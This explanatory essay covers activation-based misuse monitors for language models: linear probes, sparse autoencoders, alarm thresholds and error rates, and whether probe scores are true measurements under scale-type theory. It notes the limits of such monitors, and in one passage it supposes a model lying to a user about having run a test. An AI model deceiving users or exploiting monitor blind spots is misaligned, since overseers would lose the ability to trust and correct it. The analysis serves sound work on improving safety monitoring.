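# Whether Language Model Feature Activations Are Measurements That Can Support Safety Alarm Thresholds

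## How a monitor turns activations into an alarm

Companies that run large language models check the traffic for misuse, such as requests for help breaking into a computer network. A second language model can read the text for this, but a method that takes less computation uses activations, the numbers that the first model computes internally while it processes a request. An activation monitor combines these numbers into one score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Several large developers now run such monitors, and the thresholds help determine which conversations go ahead. It therefore matters whether a score of 6 means a definite amount more of something than a 5, as on a thermometer, or only a higher rank.

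The tools come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the simplest of them, the linear probe, in 2016. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers spent the next few years training probes to find out what information a network's layers carry, such as sentence length or a word's grammatical category. Researchers later used probes for safety monitoring.

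### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The vector also reflects the text that came before, so the word "shell" gets different numbers in a recipe for oysters than in a message about a web server. In Beam, a model from Reflection AI, each vector has 5,120 entries.

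A linear probe turns one such vector into one number. Write x for the activation vector and w for a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant b:

s = w·x + b

Suppose the vector has only three entries, (3, 1, 2), with weights (2, −1, 1.5) and b = −2. The probe score, also called the logit, is then s = 6 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 6. Many monitors then apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 6 becomes 0.998. The sigmoid preserves order, so a threshold of 5 on the score produces the same alarms as a threshold of 0.993 on the sigmoid output.

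The weights come from labelled examples. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used a collection with 86,800 training prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless. The developer runs the prompts through the language model, saves the activation vectors and adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, leaving the language model unchanged. For a prompt with score s, the penalty is log(1 + e^(−s)) if the prompt is harmful and log(1 + e^s) if it is harmless. The penalty for a harmful prompt is therefore 0.69 at a score of 0 and 0.0025 at a score of 6. Training raises the scores of harmful prompts and lowers those of harmless ones, and a prompt has less and less effect as its score moves further onto the correct side of 0.

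This procedure is logistic regression, which Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat as the baseline method in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The training labels have only two values, so they don't distinguish a mildly harmful request from a catastrophic one.

Developers also build larger probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, trained on Beam's activations, that carries a running memory from each token to the next. The probe's last step is still a weighted sum plus a constant.

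### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields a different sort of number. It is a second network, which learns without labels to rewrite activation vectors in a longer but mostly empty form. In the basic design the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc is a large table of weights, b_enc is a list of constants and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of f are the feature activations. The decoder then tries to get the original vector back:

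x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, a vector with as many entries as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then adds up the results and the constant vector b_dec to get x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that x̂ is close to x while nearly all entries of f are zero. For one token, x̂ might be b_dec plus 7.5 times one direction, 2.1 times another, and small multiples of a few dozen more. People work out what a direction stands for after training, by looking at the texts on which its feature is active.

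The interpretability company Goodfire built an SAE of this family for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The SAE has 32,768 features, eight for every entry in the activation vector. Its encoder keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

A monitor can compare a single feature activation with a threshold. It can also feed many feature activations into a classifier trained on labelled examples and compare the classifier's output with a threshold. Neither method uses the decoder.

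### From token scores to one decision

A request of several hundred tokens produces several hundred probe scores, which the monitor must reduce to one number to compare with the alarm threshold. For example, an invented request of eight tokens might have the scores −4, −3, −1, 2, 6, 5, 1 and −2, with a threshold of 5. A monitor that uses the maximum score, 6, raises the alarm. A monitor that uses the mean, 0.5, does not, and neither does one that uses the highest average of any three neighbouring tokens, 4.3. The activations and the probe's weights are the same in all three cases, so the different results come only from how the developer chose to summarise the scores.

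*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over a sliding window of tokens because a single token with an unusually high score could otherwise flag a whole exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that averaging over the entire text dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a very long prompt, so some of its probes use the highest token score or the highest windowed average. With a maximum, however, each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm.

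Because the monitor scores each token as it arrives, it can also act before the exchange ends. In one harmful request that Alfano and colleagues plot, the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens, and the monitor alerts at the first token above the threshold. If the model then refuses, the score should drop again so that the refusal can reach the user. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for running probes during generation. A probe on the generation path can abort a request before the next token appears, and the operator decides in advance whether a request continues or stops if the probe takes too long.

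An alarm can block an exchange or send it for further review. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes those that score above its threshold to a stronger classifier. Because the probe doesn't block anything on its own, Anthropic can set its threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage. Kramár and colleagues tested two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest.

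### Counting the errors

Any threshold will usually leave some harmful requests below it and some harmless ones above it. The table gives invented counts for a test with 1,100 requests.

| Probe score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 to 5 | 15 | 180 |
| Below 0 | 5 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 5, the monitor flags 20 of the 1,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 2%, and misses 20 of the 100 harmful ones, a false negative rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0 cuts the false negative rate to 5% but raises the false positive rate to 20%. Even a 2% false positive rate is high for live traffic, where misuse is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. With the threshold at 5, the monitor would catch 80 of these and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

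The AUC, which does not depend on any particular threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The requests in the table form 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request is in a higher band in 90,400 of these pairs, and the two share a band in 8,300. Counting each tied pair as half gives an AUC of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would not change it.

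A monitor can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the low false positive rates operators need, because the AUC also covers rates too high to use, such as stopping half of all harmless traffic. Alfano and colleagues therefore also report the area for false positive rates up to 10%. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, their probe had the highest full AUC of the methods they compared, at 0.962, but all three language-model classifiers scored higher than the probe on the restricted area.

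An error rate also depends on what counts as one case. At a single pair of thresholds, the same probe flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations but 10.8% of harmless chunks, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation within a conversation. Most of the difference came from harmful conversations, where the probe flagged 21% of harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless conversations. When the researchers checked those alarms by hand, many of the chunks labelled harmless appeared to contain harmful content, so some of the false positives are probably labelling errors.

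### The case for reusing activations

The main attraction of monitoring activations is its low cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring with a second model of similar ability can double the cost of serving a request. Since most requests are harmless, nearly all of that extra money is spent on requests that didn't need checking. A probe instead reuses activations the model already computed to produce its answer. On a vector with 5,120 entries, a linear probe adds 5,120 multiplications per token, while a second language model would need billions.

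Estimates of how much computation probes save vary with the comparison. Kramár and colleagues estimate that language-model classifiers of comparable accuracy use more than 10,000 times as much computation as their probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a millionfold saving over medium-sized language-model monitors. Researchers at Anthropic reported on the company's Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that a linear probe performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation.

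Running a probe still slows a live service. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss of output when the probe shared a processor with Beam, and the wait for the first token grew from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

Probes on their own have tended to be less accurate than language-model classifiers, which is why developers pair the two. Pairing also helps because, according to *Activation Monitoring* (2024), the errors of probes and text classifiers are uncorrelated, so one can catch cases that the other misses. With specialised training, a probe can be the more accurate of the two. The Reflection AI probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. However, the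 probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model working from a written policy.

### Monitors now in use

Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyber attacks, and a study by Kramár and colleagues informed that deployment. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic, adding about 1% to computation. Cunningham and colleagues tested the full system in a shadow deployment, which ran on real traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%.

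OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models on internal traffic. Activation probes form "Layer 0". Above them are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and further automated investigation, followed by human responders.

Deployments built on sparse autoencoders are rarer. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, adopted one to find and filter out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* calls it the first known enterprise use of sparse autoencoders as a guardrail for language models. It differs from the probes at the large laboratories in two ways. First, it runs on Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model, so it saves compute because Llama is small, not because it reuses activations the main model has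 already computed. Second, a random forest, which is a classifier made of many decision trees, uses the features together to predict the type of personal data for each token, so no single feature activation decides the result.

### What "6 against a threshold of 5" would have to mean

An operator who sees "score 6, threshold 5" in a log may read it like a temperature one degree over a limit. Thermometer readings have several properties that the score may not share. Warmer things get higher numbers, and the difference between 5 and 6 degrees is the same amount of temperature as the difference between 30 and 31. A second thermometer in the same room gives the same reading, and a reading of 6 on either one will stand for the same temperature next month. On the kelvin scale, zero is the lowest possible temperature and twice the number is twice the temperature.

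Training a probe guarantees none of this. The training labels were yes or no, and the size of the probe's unit is an arbitrary result of training. If w, b and the threshold were all doubled, the log would show 12 against 10 instead of 6 against 5, with exactly the same alarms. Alfano and colleagues already use separate thresholds for what users write and what the model writes, because harmless text of the two kinds scores differently. An alarm can still work well enough if harmful cases mostly score above harmless ones. For the 6 to be a reading in the thermometer's sense, some quantity, perhaps the harmfulness of the request or the strength of the evidence for it, would have to rise whenever the score rises. Even then, equal steps in the score might not match equal amounts of that quantity, and a score of zero might not mean that there is none of it.

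## Scale types and what makes a number a measurement

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members concentrated on the sone scale, which gives numbers for how loud a sound seems to a listener, and they still disagreed in their final report of 1940. The physicist Norman Campbell held that measurement requires a way of physically combining things, such as putting two weights on the same pan of a balance. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, summarize his argument in three steps: measurement needs an experimental test of quantity, only physical combination provides one, and psychology has no such operation. Harmful requests present the same difficulty, since nobody can combine two of them into one that is exactly twice as harmful.

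### Stevens's four scale types

The psychologist Stevens (1946) thought this idea of measurement was too narrow. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, he paraphrased Campbell to define measurement as the "assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Different rules produce different scales, which Stevens classified by their permissible transformations, the changes to the numbers that preserve all of the scale's information.

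| Scale type | Permissible transformation | What the transformation preserves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement | Which items share a number | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Also the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Also the ratios between differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Also the ratios between the numbers themselves | Length |

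Each row allows fewer changes than the row above it because its numbers carry more information. The hardness scale records only which mineral is harder, so replacing the values 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 500 would lose no information. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which moves the zero and changes the size of the degree. For length, only the unit can change. Multiplying metres by 3.28 gives feet, but adding 5 to every length would turn rods of 1 and 2 metres into 6 and 7, and the second would no longer be twice the first.

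Stevens also held that medians suit ordinal scales, while means and standard deviations need at least an interval scale. He applied this rule less strictly than his reputation suggests. He wrote that most psychological scales were ordinal and that psychologists averaged them anyway, often with fruitful results. He saw little point in outlawing the practice, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

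### Meaningful statements

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if it remains true or remains false under every permissible transformation of the scale. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, apply this definition to the claim that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36, and in kelvin the ratio is about 1.04. Fahrenheit represents temperature as well as Celsius does, so the "twice" comes from where Celsius puts its zero.

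Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves comparisons between temperature differences. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. A meaningful statement can also be false. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

On an ordinal scale, a comparison of means can reverse when the numbers change but their order doesn't. Ferrante and colleagues number the official sweetness grades of sparkling wine by each grade's upper sugar limit, then imagine two wineries that each make five bottles. The first winery's bottles score 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, and the second's score 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring every number keeps the grades in the same order but gives the second winery the higher mean, 534.2 against 305.8. The first winery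 has the higher median both times. Some monitors use the same arithmetic when they average their token scores.

### How observations fix the scale type

A consistent rule for assigning numbers may not settle which transformations of those numbers are permissible. Researchers have to work that out from the things they measure. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky explained how in *Foundations of Measurement* (three volumes, 1971 to 1990), which developed the representational theory of measurement.

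The theory starts from an empirical structure, meaning a set of objects and some relations among them that people can observe without using numbers. With rods, anyone can put two side by side to see which is longer, and can lay two end to end to make a longer one. Measuring length means finding a map φ from rods to positive numbers such that

φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when rod a is at least as long as rod b

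φ(a∘b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

where a∘b is the two rods laid end to end.

A representation theorem gives conditions under which such a map exists. For rods, if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a must be at least as long as c. Joining a to b must give the same length as joining b to a, and joining the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer. Enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, must be longer than any given rod. A person could check most of these conditions by comparing rods directly, without a ruler.

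A uniqueness theorem then shows which other ways of assigning numbers would work equally well, and this determines the scale type. Suppose rods of 2 and 3 units together match a rod of 5. Doubling every number keeps the sum correct, since 4 + 6 = 10. Squaring every number makes the sum wrong, since 4 + 9 is not 25, and so does adding 1 to every number, since 3 + 4 is not 6. Only multiplying by a positive constant works in general, so length is a ratio scale. If people could compare rods but never join them, squaring would work as well as doubling, and the same numbers would form only an ordinal scale.

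An interval scale requires observing whether the gap from a to b is at least as large as the gap from c to d. These comparisons must also combine consistently. If the gap from x to y is at least as large as that from x′ to y′, and the gap from y to z is at least as large as that from y′ to z′, then the gap from x to z must be at least as large as that from x′ to z′.

### Intervals without physical combination

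People often find it easier to rank things than to compare the sizes of the differences between them. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that rankings can be enough for measurement, provided that two separate factors affect the attribute. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, refuted Campbell's claim that measurement requires physically combining objects.

In one of Luce and Suppes's examples, a reward's attractiveness depends on its size and on how long the person must wait for it. Suppose someone ranks nine rewards from 1 (least attractive) to 9 (most attractive).

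| | In 3 weeks | In 2 weeks | In 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| $20 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| $30 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

This invented person always prefers more money and less waiting, but no sum of one number for the money and another for the wait can reproduce the person's ranking. The person prefers $20 in three weeks to $10 in two, so in any such sum, going from $10 to $20 must add more than cutting the wait from three weeks to two. The person also prefers $30 in two weeks to $20 in one, so going from $20 to $30 must add more than cutting the wait from two weeks to one. Together, these imply that going from $10 to $30 must add more than cutting the wait from three weeks to one. The person should then prefer $30 in three weeks to $10 in one week, but the table has them the other way round, at ranks 4 and 5.

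The ranking fails a test that theorists call double cancellation. Write (a, x) for the combination of level a of one factor with level x of the other, and ≿ for "ranks at least as high as". Then for any levels a, b and c of the first factor and x, y and z of the second:

if (a, y) ≿ (b, x) and (b, z) ≿ (c, y), then (a, z) ≿ (c, x)

On an additive scale, the two conditions are a + y ≥ b + x and b + z ≥ c + y. Adding them and cancelling b and y from both sides leaves a + z ≥ c + x.

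If the person swapped ranks 4 and 5, the ranking would pass. Giving the three amounts the values 0, 8 and 13 and the three waits the values 0, 6 and 10 would then put all nine sums in the ranked order. A value of 13.5 would work as well as 13, because nine rewards don't determine the values exactly. When both factors vary finely enough and the theory's other conditions hold, only the unit and the zero points remain free, so judgements of more and less are enough to produce an interval scale.

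Passing the test on a small grid is weak evidence of an additive scale. There are 42 ways to rank nine rewards that favour more money and less waiting, and 36 of them pass. The test is stricter on larger grids. Real judgements contain errors, so a few violations do not refute an additive scale, and researchers have developed statistical versions of the test to allow for this.

### The critics

Frederic Lord, a specialist in mental testing, attacked Stevens's rules in 1953 with a story about football shirt numbers, the standard example of a nominal scale. Players suspect that the machine issuing their numbers has been giving them low ones. A statistician averages the numbers and finds that so low an average is unlikely to be due to chance. When told that shirt numbers can't be averaged, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The average answers a sensible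 question about the machine, even though Stevens's rules forbid averaging numbers on a nominal scale.

Scholten and Borsboom replied in 2009 that the question was about the machine, not the players. The average shows how far someone has tampered with the machine, and they proved that the numbers form an interval scale for this attribute. Similarly, a monitor's operator can compare this week's average probe score with last week's to see whether the probe's output has shifted, even if the average does not measure how harmful the traffic was.

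Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson considered scale types a poor guide to analysis in general. Ferrante and colleagues summarise the pair's view as being that any operation is admissible once one is working with numbers. Good arguments support this view. Data do not come with a scale type attached, and one number can serve several purposes. A queue ticket marked 40 identifies a customer, gives their place in line and shows how many tickets have been issued so far. The validity of a significance test depends on how the researcher sampled the data and how the values are distributed, whatever the scale. An analyst who refused to average ordinal scores might miss a real pattern.

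These are good reasons not to let scale types determine which statistics to use. They are weaker objections to the requirement of meaningfulness, which applies to the conclusions drawn from those statistics. The two wineries' averages are calculated correctly under both numberings of the grades. But it would be a mistake to conclude from either numbering that one winery makes sweeter wine on average, because the other is equally good and gives the opposite answer.

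Joel Michell, a psychologist, thinks his colleagues have demanded too little evidence. In his later work Stevens asked people to match numbers to sensations so that the numbers preserved the ratios between the sensations, and he took the orderly results as evidence of a ratio scale. According to Luce and Suppes, Michell regards this inference as little more than a play on the word "ratio", which appears in both the instructions and the name of the scale. In 1860 Gustav Fechner had similarly counted just noticeable differences in sensation as equal steps without showing that they were equal.

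Michell objects more broadly that psychologists assume attributes are quantitative without testing this. *Measurement Theory*, an online textbook chapter, reports that Kyngdon and Sijtsma share his doubts about standard practice, and that on this view conjoint measurement provides a stronger foundation. If an attribute has an order but no definite intervals, no statistical model can supply them. Harmfulness may be such an attribute, but a trained probe produces scores with several decimal places whether or not harmfulness is quantitative.

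### A precedent from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have already debated these points using data. One of their standard measures, reciprocal rank, depends on the position of the first relevant result. A page of results scores 1 if that result comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and 0 if there is none. Researchers average the scores over many queries to decide which engine is better.

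Suppose a query's score is 1 divided by the position of its first relevant result, or 0 if none of the first three results is relevant. For three queries, engine A has its first relevant result in positions 1, 3 and 3, while engine B has it in position 2 every time. A has the higher average score, 0.56 against 0.50. But if only the order of the possible scores 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 is meaningful, we could equally use the evenly spaced values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A would still average 0.56, but B would average 0.67 and win.

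Ferrante and colleagues hold that reciprocal rank is only ordinal. The score drops as much when the first relevant result moves from first place to second as when it falls from second place and no relevant result remains. Fuhr had earlier given this as a reason never to compute the measure. In their 2021 paper, Ferrante and colleagues used standard test collections and replaced the scores of seven common measures with evenly spaced ranks. On average, this changed 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The experiment shows that assumptions about scale can alter real findings, but not which set of findings was right.

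Moffat (2022) objected in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that an interval scale does not require evenly spaced observations. His example is a university with four grades of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced, yet the university can still calculate its average salary. In his view, reciprocal rank is equally sound if researchers can argue that users value results in the proportions it assigns.

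The reply in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) rests on an axiom called solvability, which requires that whenever one gap is larger than another, some object marks off the smaller gap inside the larger. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr read this as requiring equal spacing, and they concluded that the salaries are not an interval scale and that nobody may average them. They added that a conclusion must be invariant to be meaningful, and that having a reason for the numbers does not make it invariant.

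Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, turned this question into a quiz. It asks for the average of eight plain numbers, then reveals that they are dollar amounts, then salaries, and finally the salaries of eight professors at a university with only four pay levels. Moffat's answer is $812.50 throughout. Ferro told him by email that the last version has no proper average. Moffat compares averaging to finding the balance point of a beam on which weights can sit anywhere. The dispute was already affecting peer review, because the organisers of a 2023 conference had asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averaging reciprocal rank.

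Moffat's argument about spacing is stronger. A dollar is worth the same whichever salaries a university pays, and temperatures of 2, 4 and 36 degrees have a valid average even though they are unevenly spaced. Solvability is also less essential than the reply implies. Luce and Suppes report a proof that measurement by physical combination, such as laying rods end to end, does not require solvability if another axiom is reworded.

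Ferrante and colleagues are right, however, that a plausible account of users does not establish a unit. The payroll fixes what a step between two grades of professor is worth. For reciprocal rank, the equivalent in Moffat's 2022 paper is a market survey by an imaginary company. A natural zero does not establish a unit either, which weakens his later claim that reciprocal rank is a ratio scale because a useless page scores zero. Squaring every score would keep zero at zero but change the ratios between unequal nonzero scores. A probe would need some quantity outside itself, as the payroll is for professors, to fix what a step in its score is worth.

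### Perrier's proposal for AI

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using scale types in the evaluation of AI systems. Perrier classes a model's architecture type as nominal, its leaderboard rank as ordinal, and its training time, energy use and parameter count as ratio. The example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer an ability from patterns of right and wrong answers. Psychologists dispute whether such models amount to measurement.

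The proposal would require anyone who claims to have measured something about an AI system to declare the empirical objects and their relations, the numerical system, the map from the empirical system to the numerical one, and the transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. Perrier also lists obstacles: one system may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, so no single order exists, and a measure that is stable in one setting may lose its validity in another. The paper outlines a research programme and does not test any particular measure.

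For a linear probe, two of the four declarations are easy to make. The numbers are the real numbers, and the map is the weighted sum of activations. The empirical relations are harder, because the training labels only divide requests into harmful and harmless. That division alone gives no basis for declaring which transformations are permissible.

### Tests for each scale type

Stevens ended his paper with a quick test for ruling out scale types. If a scale serves its purpose just as well after a constant is added to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still does after the values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale either, and if any two values can be swapped, it is only nominal. A monitor that compares one score with one threshold raises the same alarms when both are cubed, because cubing preserves their order. For example, a score of 6 and a threshold of 5 become 216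 and 125. Even perfectly accurate alarms therefore cannot show that the score is more than ordinal.

A nominal claim requires only that cases with the same label belong together. We can test this for a monitor's two outputs, alarm and no alarm, by checking its error rates.

To claim an ordinal scale of harmfulness, a developer needs a ranking of requests from a source other than the probe, such as people who judge which of two requests is worse. Their judgements must be consistent, so that nobody finds a worse than b, b worse than c and c worse than a. The probe's score must then follow that ranking among harmful requests as well as between harmful and harmless ones. A high AUC on yes-or-no labels does not establish this, because a probe could score every harmful request above every harmless one, for a perfect AUC of 1, and still score a petty fraud above a plan for mass murder.

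Showing that a probe score is an interval scale requires evidence about the size of the gaps between requests. Judges could compare the gaps directly, or they could rank requests that vary in two ways, such as the severity of the harm and the detail of the instructions, and a researcher could check the rankings for double cancellation. If either method yields an interval scale, plotting the probe score against it should give a straight line. A curve that always rises would mean that the score is ordinal, though a suitable transformation could turn it into an interval scale. A researcher could also find an outside quantity that already has a unit, such as money in dollars, and check whether a one-point rise in the score matches the same amount of that quantity at the bottom, middle and top of the range.

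A ratio claim requires all of this and a zero that means the property is absent. Requests with none of the property must score 0, requests with some of it must score above 0, and a doubled score must mean a doubled amount everywhere on the scale. A score can be 0 for other reasons, such as a formula that replaces negative values with 0, so a developer has to check what the zeros mean.

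## What a feature score could be measuring

A developer who tests a score against a human ranking has to know that both measure the same quantity. For a monitor that detects hostile messages, a higher score could mean at least four things. The message might be more hostile, or more likely to be hostile at all. The model might represent hostility more strongly as it reads, or that representation might have more influence on what the model does next. Researchers often use "strength" or "intensity" for any of these.

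### Four candidate quantities

The degree of a property is how much of it a text has. People can judge degree without running a model, for example by reading two messages and deciding which is more hostile.

The probability of a property, such as hostility, is the chance that a text has it at all, given some evidence. Defining it requires a cutoff between hostile and non-hostile texts, and a population of cases. Suppose an operator collects every message from last month that shares a particular wording and context, and reviewers who know what the senders meant find 30% of them hostile. The probability is then 0.3 for that operator's traffic, and could differ for another company's.

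The strength of a representation belongs to the model. Suppose the activation vector at one layer is the sum

x = b + a·d + c·e + …

where b is a constant vector, d and e are directions of length 1 that stand for two concepts, and the numbers a and c set how much of each goes into the sum. The strength of the first concept is a. It has no value until someone names the model, the layer and the direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount how much the choice of concept can matter. Researchers trained probes on a model of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white ones were 62% to 75% accurate, but probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. A developer's definition of "hostile" may similarly miss the distinction that a language model draws.

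The effect of a representation is the change in some chosen output when a researcher alters the representation and nothing else. If the output is a refusal, one definition is

effect = P(refusal | x) − P(refusal | x − a·d)

If removing the hostility component lowers the chance of a refusal from 80% to 10%, the effect is 0.7.

A network can represent a feature strongly without that feature affecting its output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can separate two kinds of input perfectly at one layer and still produce the same output for both, because a later layer can map them to the same point. A probe at the earlier layer would still tell them apart.

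### Cases that separate them

Suppose one message reads "That was a lazy answer", which is mildly hostile, and another reads "I know which train you take home", which might be a friend offering to meet someone at the station, or a death threat. Say the probability of hostility is 99% for the first and 30% for the second. A score that tracked probability would rank the first message higher. The second message has no single degree of hostility until someone settles what it means, but if it is a threat, it is far more hostile than the first.

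A 3,000-word history of chemical weapons and a five-word request for a nerve agent recipe are both certainly about chemical weapons. The history contains much more on the subject, and the model may represent the concept on hundreds of tokens in the text. Yet the concept probably affects refusal more for the request, since a well-trained model would answer questions about the history.

| Quantity | Hostility: remark or possible threat? | Chemical weapons: history or request? |
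|---|---|---|
| Degree in the text | The threat, if it is one | The history |
| Probability that the property is present | The remark | Equal, both near 1 |
| Strength of representation | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Effect on refusal | Depends on the model | The request, if the model refuses it |

The second pair also shows that a developer can choose the wrong property. A threshold on a chemical weapons feature might stop the historian and let the request through. Probes for harmfulness itself sometimes flag harmless requests that sound harmful.

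### Which quantity an alarm needs

Suppose an operator screening for misuse sees two messages. The first has a 0.99 probability of being a mild insult, and the second has a 0.3 probability of being a death threat. A review costs $1, missing a mild insult does $0.50 of harm, and missing a death threat does $1,000. The expected harm from ignoring the first message is 0.99 × $0.50, or about $0.50, so it isn't worth reviewing. For the second it is 0.3 × $1,000, or $300, so a review is worthwhile. No threshold on the probability of hostility can select only the second message, because the first is more likely to be hostile.

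A misuse alarm therefore needs both the probability of harm and its severity. Probability is enough only when all the harmful cases are about equally bad, or when the monitor has a separate score for each level of severity. The strength of the model's representation matters to the operator only as evidence of how likely and how severe the harm is.

The effect matters more when the monitor is meant to detect misconduct by the model itself. A model may represent deception strongly both when it writes dialogue for a swindler in a novel and when it lies to a user about whether it ran a test. The operator needs to know whether the representation is causing the model itself to tell the user something false. Measuring this directly would require running part of the model again with the representation removed. An ordinary probe only reads the activations, so it can't distinguish a representation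 that the model uses from one that it doesn't.

### What yes-or-no labels teach a probe

Suppose a training set contains mild insults and death threats, and 98% of each kind are labeled "hostile". The training penalty ignores severity, so its average is lowest when both kinds score about 3.9. Training therefore pushes the probe's score to reflect how probable the label is for each kind of message, but does not directly push it to reflect severity.

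A probe can still learn degree from the labellers' mistakes. Suppose hostility runs from 0 to 10 and labellers try to answer "yes" for messages above 3, but sometimes misjudge. The share of "yes" labels might be 27% for messages at level 2, 73% at level 4, 95% at level 6 and 99.8% at level 9. A probe that learned these probabilities would also rank the messages by how hostile they are. If the labellers never made mistakes, they would answer "yes" for every message above 3, so their labels would not distinguish level 4 from level 9.

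Even with fallible labellers, the labels contain little information about how the most serious cases differ in severity. The share of "no" labels falls from 27% at level 4 to 5% at level 6, but only from about 1.8% at level 7 to 0.2% at level 9. Detecting that second difference would take hundreds of examples at each level.

A probe's score could also track severity because of how the model represents text. Extreme cases are often easier to classify, and the model may place them further from harmless text along the probe's direction. The score is a weighted sum of activations, so it keeps rising along that direction even though the training labels don't rank the examples. But the most serious requests are not always the easiest to recognise. An open request for shoplifting tips is easier to classify than a disguised request for help with a pathogen, and a probe could reasonably give the shoplifting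 request the higher score.

A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the property. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of training text in which French passages are disproportionately about men. A gender probe could then learn to respond partly to French. Similarly, a hostility probe's score might rise with the amount of swearing.

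An accurate probe also does not show that the model represents the property strongly. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed small networks a scrambled version of points in a square and trained linear probes to recover each point's two coordinates. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, the probes did this almost perfectly, even in untrained networks with random weights. But in wide untrained networks, the coordinates accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the activations, compared with 99% in a trained network. Six large vision models fell between these extremes. The experiments did not include language models, but it is mathematically true in general that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying quantity from enough random features.

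### Intensity as scaling along a direction

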